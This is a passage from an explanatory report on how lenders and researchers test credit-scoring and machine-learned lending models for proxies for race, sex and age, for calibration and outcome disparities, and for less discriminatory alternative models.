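In the first row, 12 percent of Black borrowers and 6 percent of white borrowers default whether or not they have the account. The account still predicts default in the combined data, because a larger share of account holders than of other borrowers are Black. With enough loans, the relationship would be statistically significant, so the account would meet the first of the OCC's two conditions. Holding race constant reduces the account's weight to zero in this row but only shrinks it in the third.

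The Federal Reserve's economists controlled for race in two ways. They refitted the scorecard first on white people only, and then on everyone, with a separate constant for each racial group. The second equation has the same form as a regression test, but it predicts repayment instead of the lender's decision. After estimating its weights, they dropped the racial constants and scored everyone using only the weights on the inputs. The white-only version is unaffected by differences between groups, but its weights reflect only how white borrowers behave. The second version uses all the data, but it assumes that belonging to a given group shifts every member's risk by the same amount.

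The economists could run this test because the Federal Reserve had matched credit records to race data from the Social Security Administration. They started with 301,536 people and analyzed the 232,467 who had credit scores. They also ran the test for age.

| Held constant | Group | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Black people | +0.1 |
| Race | Recent immigrants | +0.3 |
| Age | People under 30 | −0.4 |
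| Age | People 62 or older | +1.5 |
| Age | Recent immigrants | −0.7 |

Holding race constant barely narrowed the 28.3-point gap. Only about 2 percent of people's scores changed by five points or more, and the scorecard predicted repayment about as well as before. The Federal Reserve concluded that the scorecard's inputs did not stand in for race or sex to any substantial degree, but that some did stand in for age.

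The economists traced the age effect to one input, the average age of a person's accounts. Its weight grew when they held age constant, so a reviewer who looked only for inputs that lost weight would have missed it. In a further analysis published in 2012, Avery, Brevoort and Canner compared the weights for the account ages most common among people 30 or younger and among people 62 or older. The difference was 0.72 in the ordinary scorecard and about 0.97 with age held constant. The ordinary scorecard gave account age too little weight because it was a better predictor among people of the same age than across ages.

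Removing the input would have raised average scores on the main scorecard by 5.4 points for people under 30 and 6.7 points for recent immigrants, but it would have been a poor remedy because it would have made the scores less accurate. The Federal Reserve suggested keeping the input and using the weights estimated with age held constant. Avery, Brevoort and Canner noted that commercial developers usually lack the demographic data to do this, and thought the effect too small to need correcting.

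They also checked whether a stand-in effect could have kept a useful input out of the scorecard. They rebuilt the scorecard, choosing the inputs again, in eight settings that held race, sex or age constant. The selected inputs changed somewhat, but the scores of racial groups hardly moved.

Together the two studies are strong evidence that an ordinary scorecard built from credit bureau data did not rely on stand-ins for race, the effect that Avery, Brevoort and Canner called "disparate impact." They are much weaker evidence that it had no disparate impact in the legal sense, because an input can predict default equally well within every group and still burden one group more. Payment history, for example, accounted for 7.7 of the 11 points of the Black–white gap that arose within the individual scorecards. The studies' tests for stand-ins also don't show whether another model could have predicted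 default as well with a smaller gap.

### Recovering race from hundreds of inputs

The Federal Reserve's scorecard had 19 inputs, and each added or subtracted points independently of the others. A machine-learned model can have hundreds of inputs that together may identify an applicant's race even when none does alone.

Suppose each input has an SMD of only 0.2 between Black and white applicants, and the inputs are otherwise unrelated to one another. The best combination of k such inputs has an SMD of:

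0.2 × √k

The table shows how often that combination would correctly identify the Black applicant in a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white applicant. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Number of inputs | SMD of the combination | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 92% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 98% |

Real inputs carry some of the same information, so together they identify race less accurately than this. If every pair among the 100 inputs had a correlation of 0.1, the combination would be right only 67 percent of the time. An analyst can find out how much a lender's inputs reveal about race by training a second model to predict race from them.

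Boosted trees can also use combinations of inputs that a scorecard can't. In a hypothetical pool with equal numbers of Black and white applicants, half of each group answers yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, so neither answer is correlated with race. But 80 percent of the Black applicants give the same answer to both questions, compared with 20 percent of the white applicants. A scorecard that adds points for each answer cannot pick out the applicants whose answers match, but a tree can, by splitting on one answer and then the other. If Black borrowers default 12 percent of the time and white borrowers 6 percent, for reasons missing from the data, people with matching answers will default 10.8 percent of the time and everyone else 7.2 percent. The fitted model will therefore give lower scores to people whose answers match, although matching predicts default only because it is correlated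 with race.

A model may make little use of race even if race can be recovered from its inputs. The model is fitted to predict default, so identifying race improves the fit only if race predicts default beyond what the other inputs already explain.

*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) measured this gain using US mortgages made from 2009 to 2013. It compared a logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest could predict better by fitting curves and combinations of inputs that the regression missed, which the paper called flexibility, or by inferring the borrower's race from the other inputs, which it called triangulation.

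To separate triangulation from flexibility, they added race to the logistic regression. Inferring race from other inputs cannot improve a model's predictions more than including race itself, so the improvement in the regression measured what triangulation could contribute. They attributed the rest of the random forest's advantage to flexibility. Triangulation accounted for 8 percent or less of the gain in accuracy. The split depends on whether race or flexibility is added first, but they reported in a VoxEU column that the order did not change their qualitative results.

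A more flexible model can widen the racial gap in predicted risk without inferring anyone's race. Suppose the risk of default is flat until debt payments reach 40 percent of income and then climbs steeply. A model that fits a straight line will understate the risk of borrowers with very high debt payments relative to income. A more flexible model will correct this, and the gap will grow if Black borrowers are overrepresented in that group. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their simulation of the mortgage market, more borrowers from disadvantaged groups were approved, but differences in interest rates increased, mainly because of the new model's flexibility.

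The 8 percent figure is reassuring about mortgage models of that period, which used a modest number of standard inputs. It is weak evidence about a model with hundreds of inputs drawn from bank transactions or online behavior, because race may be easier to infer from those inputs and the link between race and default may differ.

An analyst can adapt the Federal Reserve's test to such a model by training the model twice, once as usual and once with race as an input. The analyst then uses the second version to score everyone as if they were the same race. If the two sets of scores are nearly identical, the original model was probably not relying on stand-ins for race. The test covers the whole model, so it can detect combinations of inputs that a review of single inputs would miss.

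The test can also miss some of the effect. Boosted trees often divide predictive weight among inputs that carry similar information, so the second version may continue to use the stand-ins alongside race. Training on white borrowers alone avoids that problem, but the sample is smaller and less representative. Outside the mortgage market, the lender would also have to use estimates of race, and errors in those estimates can distort the comparison.

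### The case against checking inputs

Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess argued in 2019 that lawyers could learn little from the inputs to a machine-learned pricing rule. They simulated a lender by repeatedly drawing samples of borrowers from the same population and fitting to each sample a model that discards unneeded inputs. The predictions for each racial group were similar across samples, but the selected inputs varied considerably, so whether a particular input appeared in the model depended partly on which borrowers happened to be drawn.

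Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, extends the argument to several proposed remedies:

- *Exclude race.* Other inputs can carry the same information. Exclusion can even increase the gap. Suppose a short credit history predicts default among white applicants but not among Black applicants, who more often borrow from lenders that do not report to credit bureaus. A model given race could allow for this difference, but one without race may penalize both groups.
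- *Exclude proxies.* In a large dataset nearly every input has some correlation with race, so a reviewer needs a cutoff, and no cutoff follows from the definition of a proxy.
- *Allow only approved inputs.* This keeps lenders dependent on traditional credit data, which can entrench the disadvantage of people with little credit history, and it can make predictions much less accurate.

Gillis concludes that regulators should test a model's outcomes instead. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that used the kind of input test she argues against. Under it, a lender could have defended its model by listing the inputs and showing that none was a close substitute for a protected characteristic. The department left the sections on algorithms out of its final rule in September 2020.

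The numerical results of these simulations call for some caution. Gillis used Boston mortgage data from 1990, which do not include repayment, so she modeled which applications lenders had denied and adjusted the predictions to match published default rates. Her simulated defaults therefore reflect the decisions of Boston's lenders, including any discrimination. The exercise in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis 2023) trains on 2,000 past borrowers and tests on 2,000 new ones, and a lender with millions of records would probably see less variation from sample to sample. But the central point, that correlated inputs can replace one another, does not depend on these data. The Federal Reserve also found, in real credit records, that removing any one input usually changed a group's average score by a point or less, because the other inputs made up for it.

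Reviewing a model's inputs can still catch crude cases without any statistics, such as a separate scorecard for Spanish speakers or a penalty for 50 ZIP codes where nearly all residents are Black. Upstart, an online lender, used information about applicants' colleges. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart had quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Relman Law, the civil rights firm that later monitored Upstart, said in its first report that the company had adjusted its model to treat students from minority-serving colleges and other colleges equally on average.

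Passing the review is much less informative than failing it. Relman Law later tested a version of Upstart's model and found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It also found disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Both findings can be true because disparities can come from inputs that predict default within every group, or from many weak proxies acting together.

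The OCC's warning about variables with little influence is also hard to apply to such models. A variable that barely affects the score is unusual in a scorecard with ten inputs, and easy to drop. But most of the inputs in a 500-input boosted-tree model barely affect the score, so a reviewer who investigated each one that differed by race would have hundreds to check.

### Feature attribution

Many developers now use software that divides a model's score among its inputs. The most common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The software starts from the average score and fills in an applicant's inputs one at a time, recording how much each changes the score. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order, or approximates that average, to get the input's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

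An analyst can average these contributions within each group. If white applicants score 35 points higher than Black applicants on average, the analyst might attribute 12 points of the gap to payment history, 8 to card use and the rest to other inputs. These averages make a model with hundreds of trees almost as easy to inspect as a table of points, and they show a reviewer where to start. But they don't separate stand-ins for race from genuine predictors. In the finance company example, the account would receive a contribution in all three rows of the table, including the first, where it signals only race.

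Correlated inputs also make the contributions unstable. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs always have the same value, and half of all applicants have a yes for both. Three models each give these applicants 40 points and everyone else zero, so the average score is 20. An applicant with two yeses scores 20 points above average, and the next table shows how two methods divide those points between the inputs. The first method fills in a missing input with values from randomly chosen applicants. The second uses only applicants who match on the inputs already filled in.

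| Model | Random applicants: input 1 | Random applicants: input 2 | Matching applicants: each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points for input 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 points for input 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 points for each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three models score every applicant identically, yet the first method gives three different answers. If input 2 were a ZIP code indicator, a reviewer might reject the second model and approve the first, even though the choice would not change any applicant's score. Retraining on slightly different data could turn one model into the other. The first method also scores applicants who could not exist, because they have a yes for one input and a no for the other.

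The second method gives consistent results, but it attributes half the influence to an input the model may not use. A lender could appear to score people by ZIP code even though its model never receives ZIP codes.

Adding up the contributions of closely related inputs reduces the problem. In the example, the two inputs together receive 20 points whichever model or method the analyst uses. But it is difficult to decide which inputs to group when several hundred overlap to different degrees. A stand-in for race that consists of many small contributions may also be spread across all the input groups.

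## Do repayment records give a better test?

An outcome test compares repayment or profit across groups after the lender has made its loans. It is one way to find out whether a model's scores are right, which examiners can't tell from reviewing the model's inputs.

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a lender dislikes lending to Black applicants, so it approves only the safest of them or charges them more than their risk warrants. Its loans to Black borrowers should then earn more than its loans to white borrowers. An analyst can check this without knowing what the lender considered in each case.

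Becker applied the idea to mortgages in a Business Week column in April 1993, six months after the Boston study appeared. He expected that if a bank discriminated, its minority borrowers would be more profitable and default less often. Yinger, in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, points out that these are different predictions, because a lender's return also depends on how much it loses after a default. Default rates are easier to observe than profits, and most of the debate in the 1990s was about them.

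### One standard, two default rates

Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10 percent. Among 100 white applicants below that limit, 50 have a 2 percent risk and 50 have an 8 percent risk. Among 100 Black applicants below it, 20 have a 2 percent risk and 80 have an 8 percent risk. The last two rows show what happens if the lender turns some of these Black applicants away.

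| Borrowers | Approved at 2% risk | Approved at 8% risk | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Black, same standard | 20 | 80 | 6.8% |
| Black, half of those at 8% denied | 20 | 40 | 6.0% |
| Black, all of those at 8% denied | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |

In the first two rows the lender applies a single standard, yet Black borrowers default more often. Someone who looked only at default rates would conclude that the lender was easier on Black applicants. Economists call this problem inframarginality. A stricter standard excludes applicants near the cutoff, but a default rate averages over all borrowers, including those far from it.

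In the third row the lender plainly discriminates, but Black borrowers still default more often than white borrowers. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found the same problem in real data on police stops in North Carolina, where it made outcome tests misleading.

### The FHA study

Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. They checked which of nearly 220,000 FHA loans made from 1987 to 1989 had ended in default by early 1993. Their equations had about 100 variables describing the loan, the borrower and the neighborhood. If lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers should have defaulted less often than white borrowers with the same characteristics.

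Among loans made in 1987, the default rate was 9.0 percent for Black borrowers and 4.3 percent for white borrowers. Recorded characteristics explained about half of this gap, leaving about 2 percentage points unexplained. Lenders also tended to lose more when a Black borrower defaulted. Berkovec and colleagues concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias in mortgage lending.

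The data contained no credit histories. The researchers estimated that this omission inflated the race coefficient by as much as 40 percent, which was not enough to change its sign. Yinger thought the omission was only part of a deeper problem. Like a study of approvals, a study of defaults has to control for what the lender knew, but it also has to control for facts the lender did not know, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would cover a missed payment.

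Suppose Black borrowers have less family help, and this raises their default rate by 3 percentage points compared with white borrowers who have identical files. If a stricter standard for Black applicants lowers their default rate by 1 point, Black borrowers will still default 2 points more often. An analyst who can't observe family help would see no sign of the stricter standard.

Such a gap also gives lenders a reason to discriminate. A lender that notices higher default rates among Black borrowers may require stronger qualifications from every Black applicant. This is called statistical discrimination, and it is illegal even if the lender is right about the average. Berkovec and colleagues acknowledged that their results were consistent with it.

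Quigley's *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* (1996) concluded that the higher default rates were no evidence about discriminatory treatment. Brueckner's *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination* (1996) worked through the algebra and found that the same default data could arise with or without prejudiced lenders. Brueckner sided with the critics, but added that Berkovec and colleagues had conceded many of the critics' points from the start.

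The critics were right that the study could not clear lenders of discrimination. A finding that Black borrowers defaulted less often than similar white borrowers would have been more informative. If unobserved disadvantages raise Black default rates, that result would have been strong evidence that lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

### Combining approvals with repayment

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce the risk of a wrong answer by using approval rates as well. Their test finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its members less often and those it approves repay more often. There are two cases:

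- *Black applicants are riskier on average.* Under a single standard, Black borrowers would repay less often than white borrowers. If they repay more often, the lender held them to a higher standard.
- *Black applicants are safer on average.* Under a single standard, the lender would approve them more often. If it approves them less often, it held them to a higher standard.

The proof assumes that as the chance of repayment rises, the Black share of applicants either only rises or only falls, though the analyst doesn't need to know which. This assumption can fail if lenders find it much easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other, and 62 and 67 percent of the approved borrowers repay, respectively. The test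 would wrongly find discrimination against the second group.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data from an online lending platform, law schools, courts and the police, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, but not to a lender's actual decisions.

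In the invented example, the test detects the discrimination in the last row, where the lender approves 20 percent of Black applicants and 98 percent of those approved repay, compared with 95 percent of white borrowers. It is inconclusive in the third row, where Black applicants have both a lower approval rate and a lower repayment rate. Gaebler and Goel found that inconclusive results become more common as the gap between the groups' average risks grows. Black and white loan applicants often differ in average risk, so the test would be inconclusive for many lenders and could not clear them.

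### An audit of an online lender

If a lender charges each borrower according to risk, an analyst can compare profits instead of default rates. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of equal size, loses everything when a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 5 percent on average from every borrower. It sets the interest rate so that:

(1 + interest rate) × (1 − risk) = 1.05

The lender charges 7.1 percent to a borrower with a 2 percent risk of default and 14.1 percent to one with an 8 percent risk. White borrowers still default at 5 percent and Black borrowers at 6.8 percent, but the lender earns 5 percent on each group. If it charged the riskier Black borrowers 16 percent, its return on all Black borrowers would rise to 6.4 percent. If it charged the riskier ones 14.1 percent but their true risk was 10 percent, its return on all Black borrowers would fall to 3.2 percent.

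Coots and colleagues ran this test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision, and the researchers had all the inputs to the platform's underwriting model. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the borrowers' payments are worth the amount lent. They reported returns between 8.3 and 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

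| Borrowers | Annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.3–8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.3–8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 8.3–8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but the difference did not cover the higher losses on their loans. By Becker's reasoning, the platform's prices favored Black borrowers over other racial groups, and men over women.

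Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was that a cautious lender might demand higher returns on riskier loans. This platform did, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and had some of the highest target returns, so loans to them should have been slightly more profitable. The second was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at turning down expensive offers. The researchers used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

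The more likely cause was poor calibration, meaning that predicted default rates did not match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. It was roughly accurate for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. To check whether the platform's own model made similar errors, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at any given rate, and women defaulted slightly less often than men.

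Adding race and sex to the reconstructed model corrected the errors. The researchers estimated how the platform's decisions would change if it used such a model:

| Applicants | Approval rate (points) | Average interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | Little change |

The platform can't lawfully make this correction, because it would be disparate treatment. Gillis had warned that excluding race from a model can hurt a minority group. Here, excluding race helped Black borrowers, but excluding sex hurt women.

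The correction hardly affected overall accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. A developer who watched only AUC would have had no reason to suspect that the model was misjudging women or Black borrowers.

The returns, interest rates and reconstructed scores all support the same conclusion, so the audit is good evidence about this platform's prices in 2019. The size of the gaps is less certain. The platform estimated race with BISG and sex from first names, and Coots and colleagues note that errors in the race estimates may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. BISG also uses addresses, so part of the improvement from adding race may have come from information about neighborhoods. Borrowers were repaying these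 loans during the pandemic, when government relief may have changed who fell behind. Other lenders use different inputs and may make different errors.

A profit test also measures only the net result of everything that affects returns. Suppose a model underestimates Black borrowers' risk and the lender separately charges more to customers who rarely compare offers, many of them Black. The two effects could cancel out and leave equal returns across racial groups. An auditor would need the lender's risk scores or target returns to separate them.

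### Does the same score mean the same risk?

Berkovec and colleagues observed that discrimination would be easy to detect if outsiders could see a lender's own measure of creditworthiness, because they could compare the lowest level the lender accepted from each group. Loan officers never recorded such a measure, but an underwriting model produces one for every applicant. However, a lender that follows its cutoff applies the same minimum score to everyone, so this comparison never shows a difference, for much the same reason that a regression with full controls gives a race coefficient of zero.

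The analyst can instead check whether borrowers with the same score repay at the same rate in each group. This avoids most of the inframarginality problem, because differences in the groups' average scores don't affect the comparison.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, did this for VantageScore 4.0 by linking credit records to census and tax data. Among people with a score of 650, these shares fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the next four years:

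| Group | Seriously late on an account |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

The score therefore understated the difference in risk between Black and white people, as the Federal Reserve had found with an earlier score in data from 2003. VantageScore's own study had found no such problem, but it estimated race from the racial makeup of ZIP codes. When Bakker and colleagues used that method on their data, the difference largely disappeared. A lender that checks calibration with rough estimates of race could miss the problem in the same way.

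A different definition of bias gives the opposite answer. Among people who did not fall seriously behind in those four years, Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had started with scores 75 points lower, on average, than white people. By this definition, the score looks too harsh on Black borrowers who pay their bills.

Both patterns can occur together, and even a perfectly calibrated model can produce the second. In the lending example, the lender knows everyone's exact risk, but nobody can know in advance who will repay. Among the borrowers who do repay, the average predicted risk is 4.9 percent for white borrowers and 6.7 percent for Black borrowers, because a larger share of the Black borrowers came from the 8 percent category.

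A calibrated model can also fail to separate good risks from bad ones within a group. Suppose half of a lender's Black applicants have a 4 percent risk of default and half have a 20 percent risk, but its model lacks the information to tell them apart and assigns them all a risk of 12 percent. The model is calibrated because 12 percent is their average risk, but a lender with a 10 percent limit rejects them all, including the half who are good risks. Gaebler and Goel note that lenders who practiced redlining similarly ignored facts that would have identified creditworthy minority applicants.

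Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit records for 50 million people and found a milder version of this problem in an older credit score, VantageScore 3.0. The score's AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. About half of the difference came from what was in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparities in approval rates by about half.

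Later research gives more reason for optimism about better models. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with a machine-learned model and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. The two findings are compatible if a better model improves predictions for these groups but is still less accurate for them than for others. A lender can check whether this is true of its own model by comparing the model's AUC across groups.

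### Loans that nobody made

An outcome test covers only the people who received loans. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a random subset of minority applicants and treats the rest fairly. The random refusals don't change the mix of risks among the minority borrowers it accepts, so their default rates and returns stay the same. The audit by Coots and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether the platform denied the right people.

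The gap in the data also affects calibration. If a lender has always denied people with scores below 600, the score could greatly overstate the default risk of Black applicants in that range without the lender ever finding out.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the risk of rejected mortgage applicants in two ways. They looked at whether these people kept up with other debts, such as car loans, because default on those debts was closely related to mortgage default among people who had both. They also looked at mortgages made just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole communities. Banks lend more freely at that time, and the extra loans show how well applicants near the cutoff repay. A lender could get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally deny, but it would have to bear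 the losses.

Repayment also takes time. Coots and colleagues published their audit in December 2025, six years after the platform made the loans. A lender may have replaced its model several times by then. It can instead look at missed payments in the first few months, but an early missed payment is not the same as a loss, and the link between them may differ across groups.

Despite these gaps, the test suits models better than it suited loan officers. An analyst needs only each borrower's group and payments to compare returns, so a model with thousands of inputs is no harder to test than a scorecard. If returns differ between groups, the model's recorded scores help the analyst find the cause.

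### Is repayment a fair yardstick?

*Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that approval rates are only half of the relevant data. If a lender applies the same credit standard to everyone, a gap in approval rates proves nothing without a comparison of the groups' default rates. Lenders have to be repaid, and a higher risk is real if a score predicts it correctly.

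The findings of Bakker and colleagues give this view some support. At age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of white people had been at least 90 days late on an account in the previous four years. The most common debts were unpaid bills for services such as phones and electricity. Companies generally offer these services on standard terms, so discrimination in loan terms is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Income and wealth together explained at most about a third of it.

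The opposing argument is that lenders partly create the records that the test relies on. Yinger pointed out that studies of mortgage "defaults" usually count foreclosures, and a lender decides when to foreclose. If a lender offers struggling white borrowers a new payment plan and forecloses on struggling Black borrowers, the records will show more defaults by Black borrowers. Overcharging a group also makes its members more likely to default, because it raises their payments. The monthly payment on a three-year loan of $9,400 is about $326 at 15 percent interest and $374 at 25 percent.

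Past denials can also weaken today's credit files, because people who could not borrow have had less chance to build a record of repayment. Blattner and Nelson warn that disparities in credit can perpetuate themselves this way. Blattner told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the data are "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons."

The choice of repayment record can change the result even when lenders treat borrowers fairly. Bakker and colleagues counted a serious delay on any account, but someone who neglects a phone bill may still pay the mortgage. They note that Blattner and Nelson found no calibration problem among mortgage applicants. A score that understates the risk of missed phone bills therefore does not necessarily understate the risk of mortgage default.

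An analyst can avoid some of these problems by counting missed payments instead of foreclosures and by comparing borrowers with similar loan terms. Repayment is then a reasonable measure of whether a model predicts accurately, but it does not show whether a group's higher risk is a result of earlier discrimination. In their account of the case law, Coots and colleagues mention no requirement that a lender show how a difference in creditworthiness arose.

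## How do lenders look for a less discriminatory model, and do they find one?

Even an accurate model fails the third step of a disparate impact claim if another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap between groups. To find out whether such a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists, the lender has to build other models and compare them with its own.

### Many equally good models

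Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a loan, and the lender can deny either everyone with a recent late payment or everyone with heavy card use. Under either rule, the lender denies 800 applicants, 160 of whom would have defaulted, but the two groups of 800 only partly overlap.

| Deny anyone with | Defaults among the 1,200 approved | Black approved | White approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
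| A late payment | 60 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Heavy card use | 60 | 58% | 62% | 0.94 |

A developer who looked only at defaults would have no reason to prefer either rule. A lender with hundreds of overlapping inputs has far more such choices, a situation that computer scientists call model multiplicity. Many fitting procedures also choose at random which borrowers or inputs to use at each stage, so running the same procedure twice can produce models that are about equally accurate but approve different people.

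Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured this variation in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026) by training thousands of models on each of three public datasets. The racial gap in approval rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. Accuracy varied less because the fitting procedure optimizes for it and does not constrain the racial gap.

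A large lender would probably see less variation. Hays and colleagues drew samples of only 3,000 records, and they note that lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. Only one of the study's datasets, of New York mortgage applications from 2017, concerned lending decisions. They cite FinRegLab's 2025 white paper *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* for an overview of industry practice.

Multiplicity changes the third step because a lender can produce alternatives by retraining its model, whereas plaintiffs who challenged a bank's written policy had to propose another policy themselves. Courts rarely reached the third step, and regulators usually settled before anyone developed a standard. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Black and others, calls less discriminatory alternatives "a legal backwater" but argues that they now exist for nearly every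 algorithm with a disparate impact.

### Dropping an input

In the simplest search, an analyst ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the gap, for example by combining each input's Shapley values with its correlation with race. Developers then drop the top-ranked input, retrain the model, and compare the new model's accuracy and adverse impact ratio (AIR) with the old one's.

The analyst needs race data to rank the inputs and measure the result, but the model is fitted without it. This makes the method easier to defend than the others, although someone who opposes all race-conscious choices could object even to removing an input because of its racial effect.

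The larger practical problem is that the remaining inputs can stand in for the one that developers removed. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested whether software could identify the inputs behind a gap. They reweighted the data until both groups had the same distribution of a suspected input, such as past bankruptcies. Doing this for one input raised the AIR by an average of 0.17, and doing it for three raised it by 0.25. On a boosted-tree model, equalizing one suspected input raised the AIR by 0.12, compared with 0.04 for an input chosen at random.

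The software could therefore find inputs that mattered, but a lender should not expect gains of that size from deleting them. Equalizing bankruptcies between the groups also makes them more alike in whatever accompanies bankruptcy, such as earlier defaults. Those differences remain in the data when a lender deletes only the bankruptcy field. Blattner and Spiess found that changing a few inputs in isolation did not account for the gap. The programs' results also differed so often that no three inputs emerged as the main causes.

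### Testing many candidates

In a broader search, developers vary the inputs and settings, train many candidates, and choose among them afterwards. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives a detailed example. The firm, also known as Relman Law, searched for alternatives to the online lender's model as follows:

1. Measure the current model's error and each group's AIR. Start a search if any AIR is below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant.
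2. Use an optimization program to pick a combination of inputs that might narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy.
3. Tune the model's settings and retrain it.
4. Calculate the candidate's error and AIRs, then repeat the process with other inputs and settings.
5. Discard any candidate that predicts too poorly or fails ordinary validation. Also discard it if it creates a significant gap for another protected group, worsens an existing one, or misjudges another group's risk.
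6. Compare the gains in AIR among the remaining candidates, and resample the data to check that the improvement is statistically significant.

Here are an invented lender's results, with accuracy measured by the area under the curve (AUC).

| Model | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.740 | 0.78 |
| A | 0.739 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.736 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.731 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.722 | 0.93 |

The lender can rule out C because B is better on both measures. The lender then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, because the search only identifies the available choices. If the lender will accept no loss in AUC, it keeps the current model. If it will accept a loss of up to 0.005, it chooses B, and if it will accept 0.02, it chooses D.

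Developers can also try different types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, calls this a horizontal search and calls a search within one type a vertical search. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues did both in their comparison of discrimination and consumer protection law. They varied the inputs and settings of five types of model, with and without methods designed to reduce gaps between groups, and kept 250 to 464 candidates for each dataset. Some of the most accurate models came from the gap-reducing methods. A lender may therefore find a model that is more accurate and has smaller gaps simply by searching harder.

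In a candidate search, developers can train the models without access to race data, and a separate compliance team then uses that data to compare the finished models. The legal objection is that the lender still chooses the final model partly because of how it affects different racial groups.

### Penalizing the gap during training

A third method gives the fitting procedure two goals. Instead of minimizing prediction error alone, it minimizes:

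prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.200 and a gap of 0.50, and another has an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.40. When λ is zero, the procedure selects the first because its error is lower. When λ is 0.05, it selects the second, because error plus λ times the gap is 0.225 for the first model and 0.223 for the second. Training with a range of values for λ produces a set of models with different combinations of accuracy and gap.

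Blattner and Spiess's team built one such method, which measures the gap as the standardized mean difference (SMD) in scores. One company's program instead maximized the AUC while trying to reach a target AIR. Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) adapted boosted trees to balance accuracy and fairness while keeping the model easy to interpret. A related technique, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first model's results, then feeds that information back into the first model's training.

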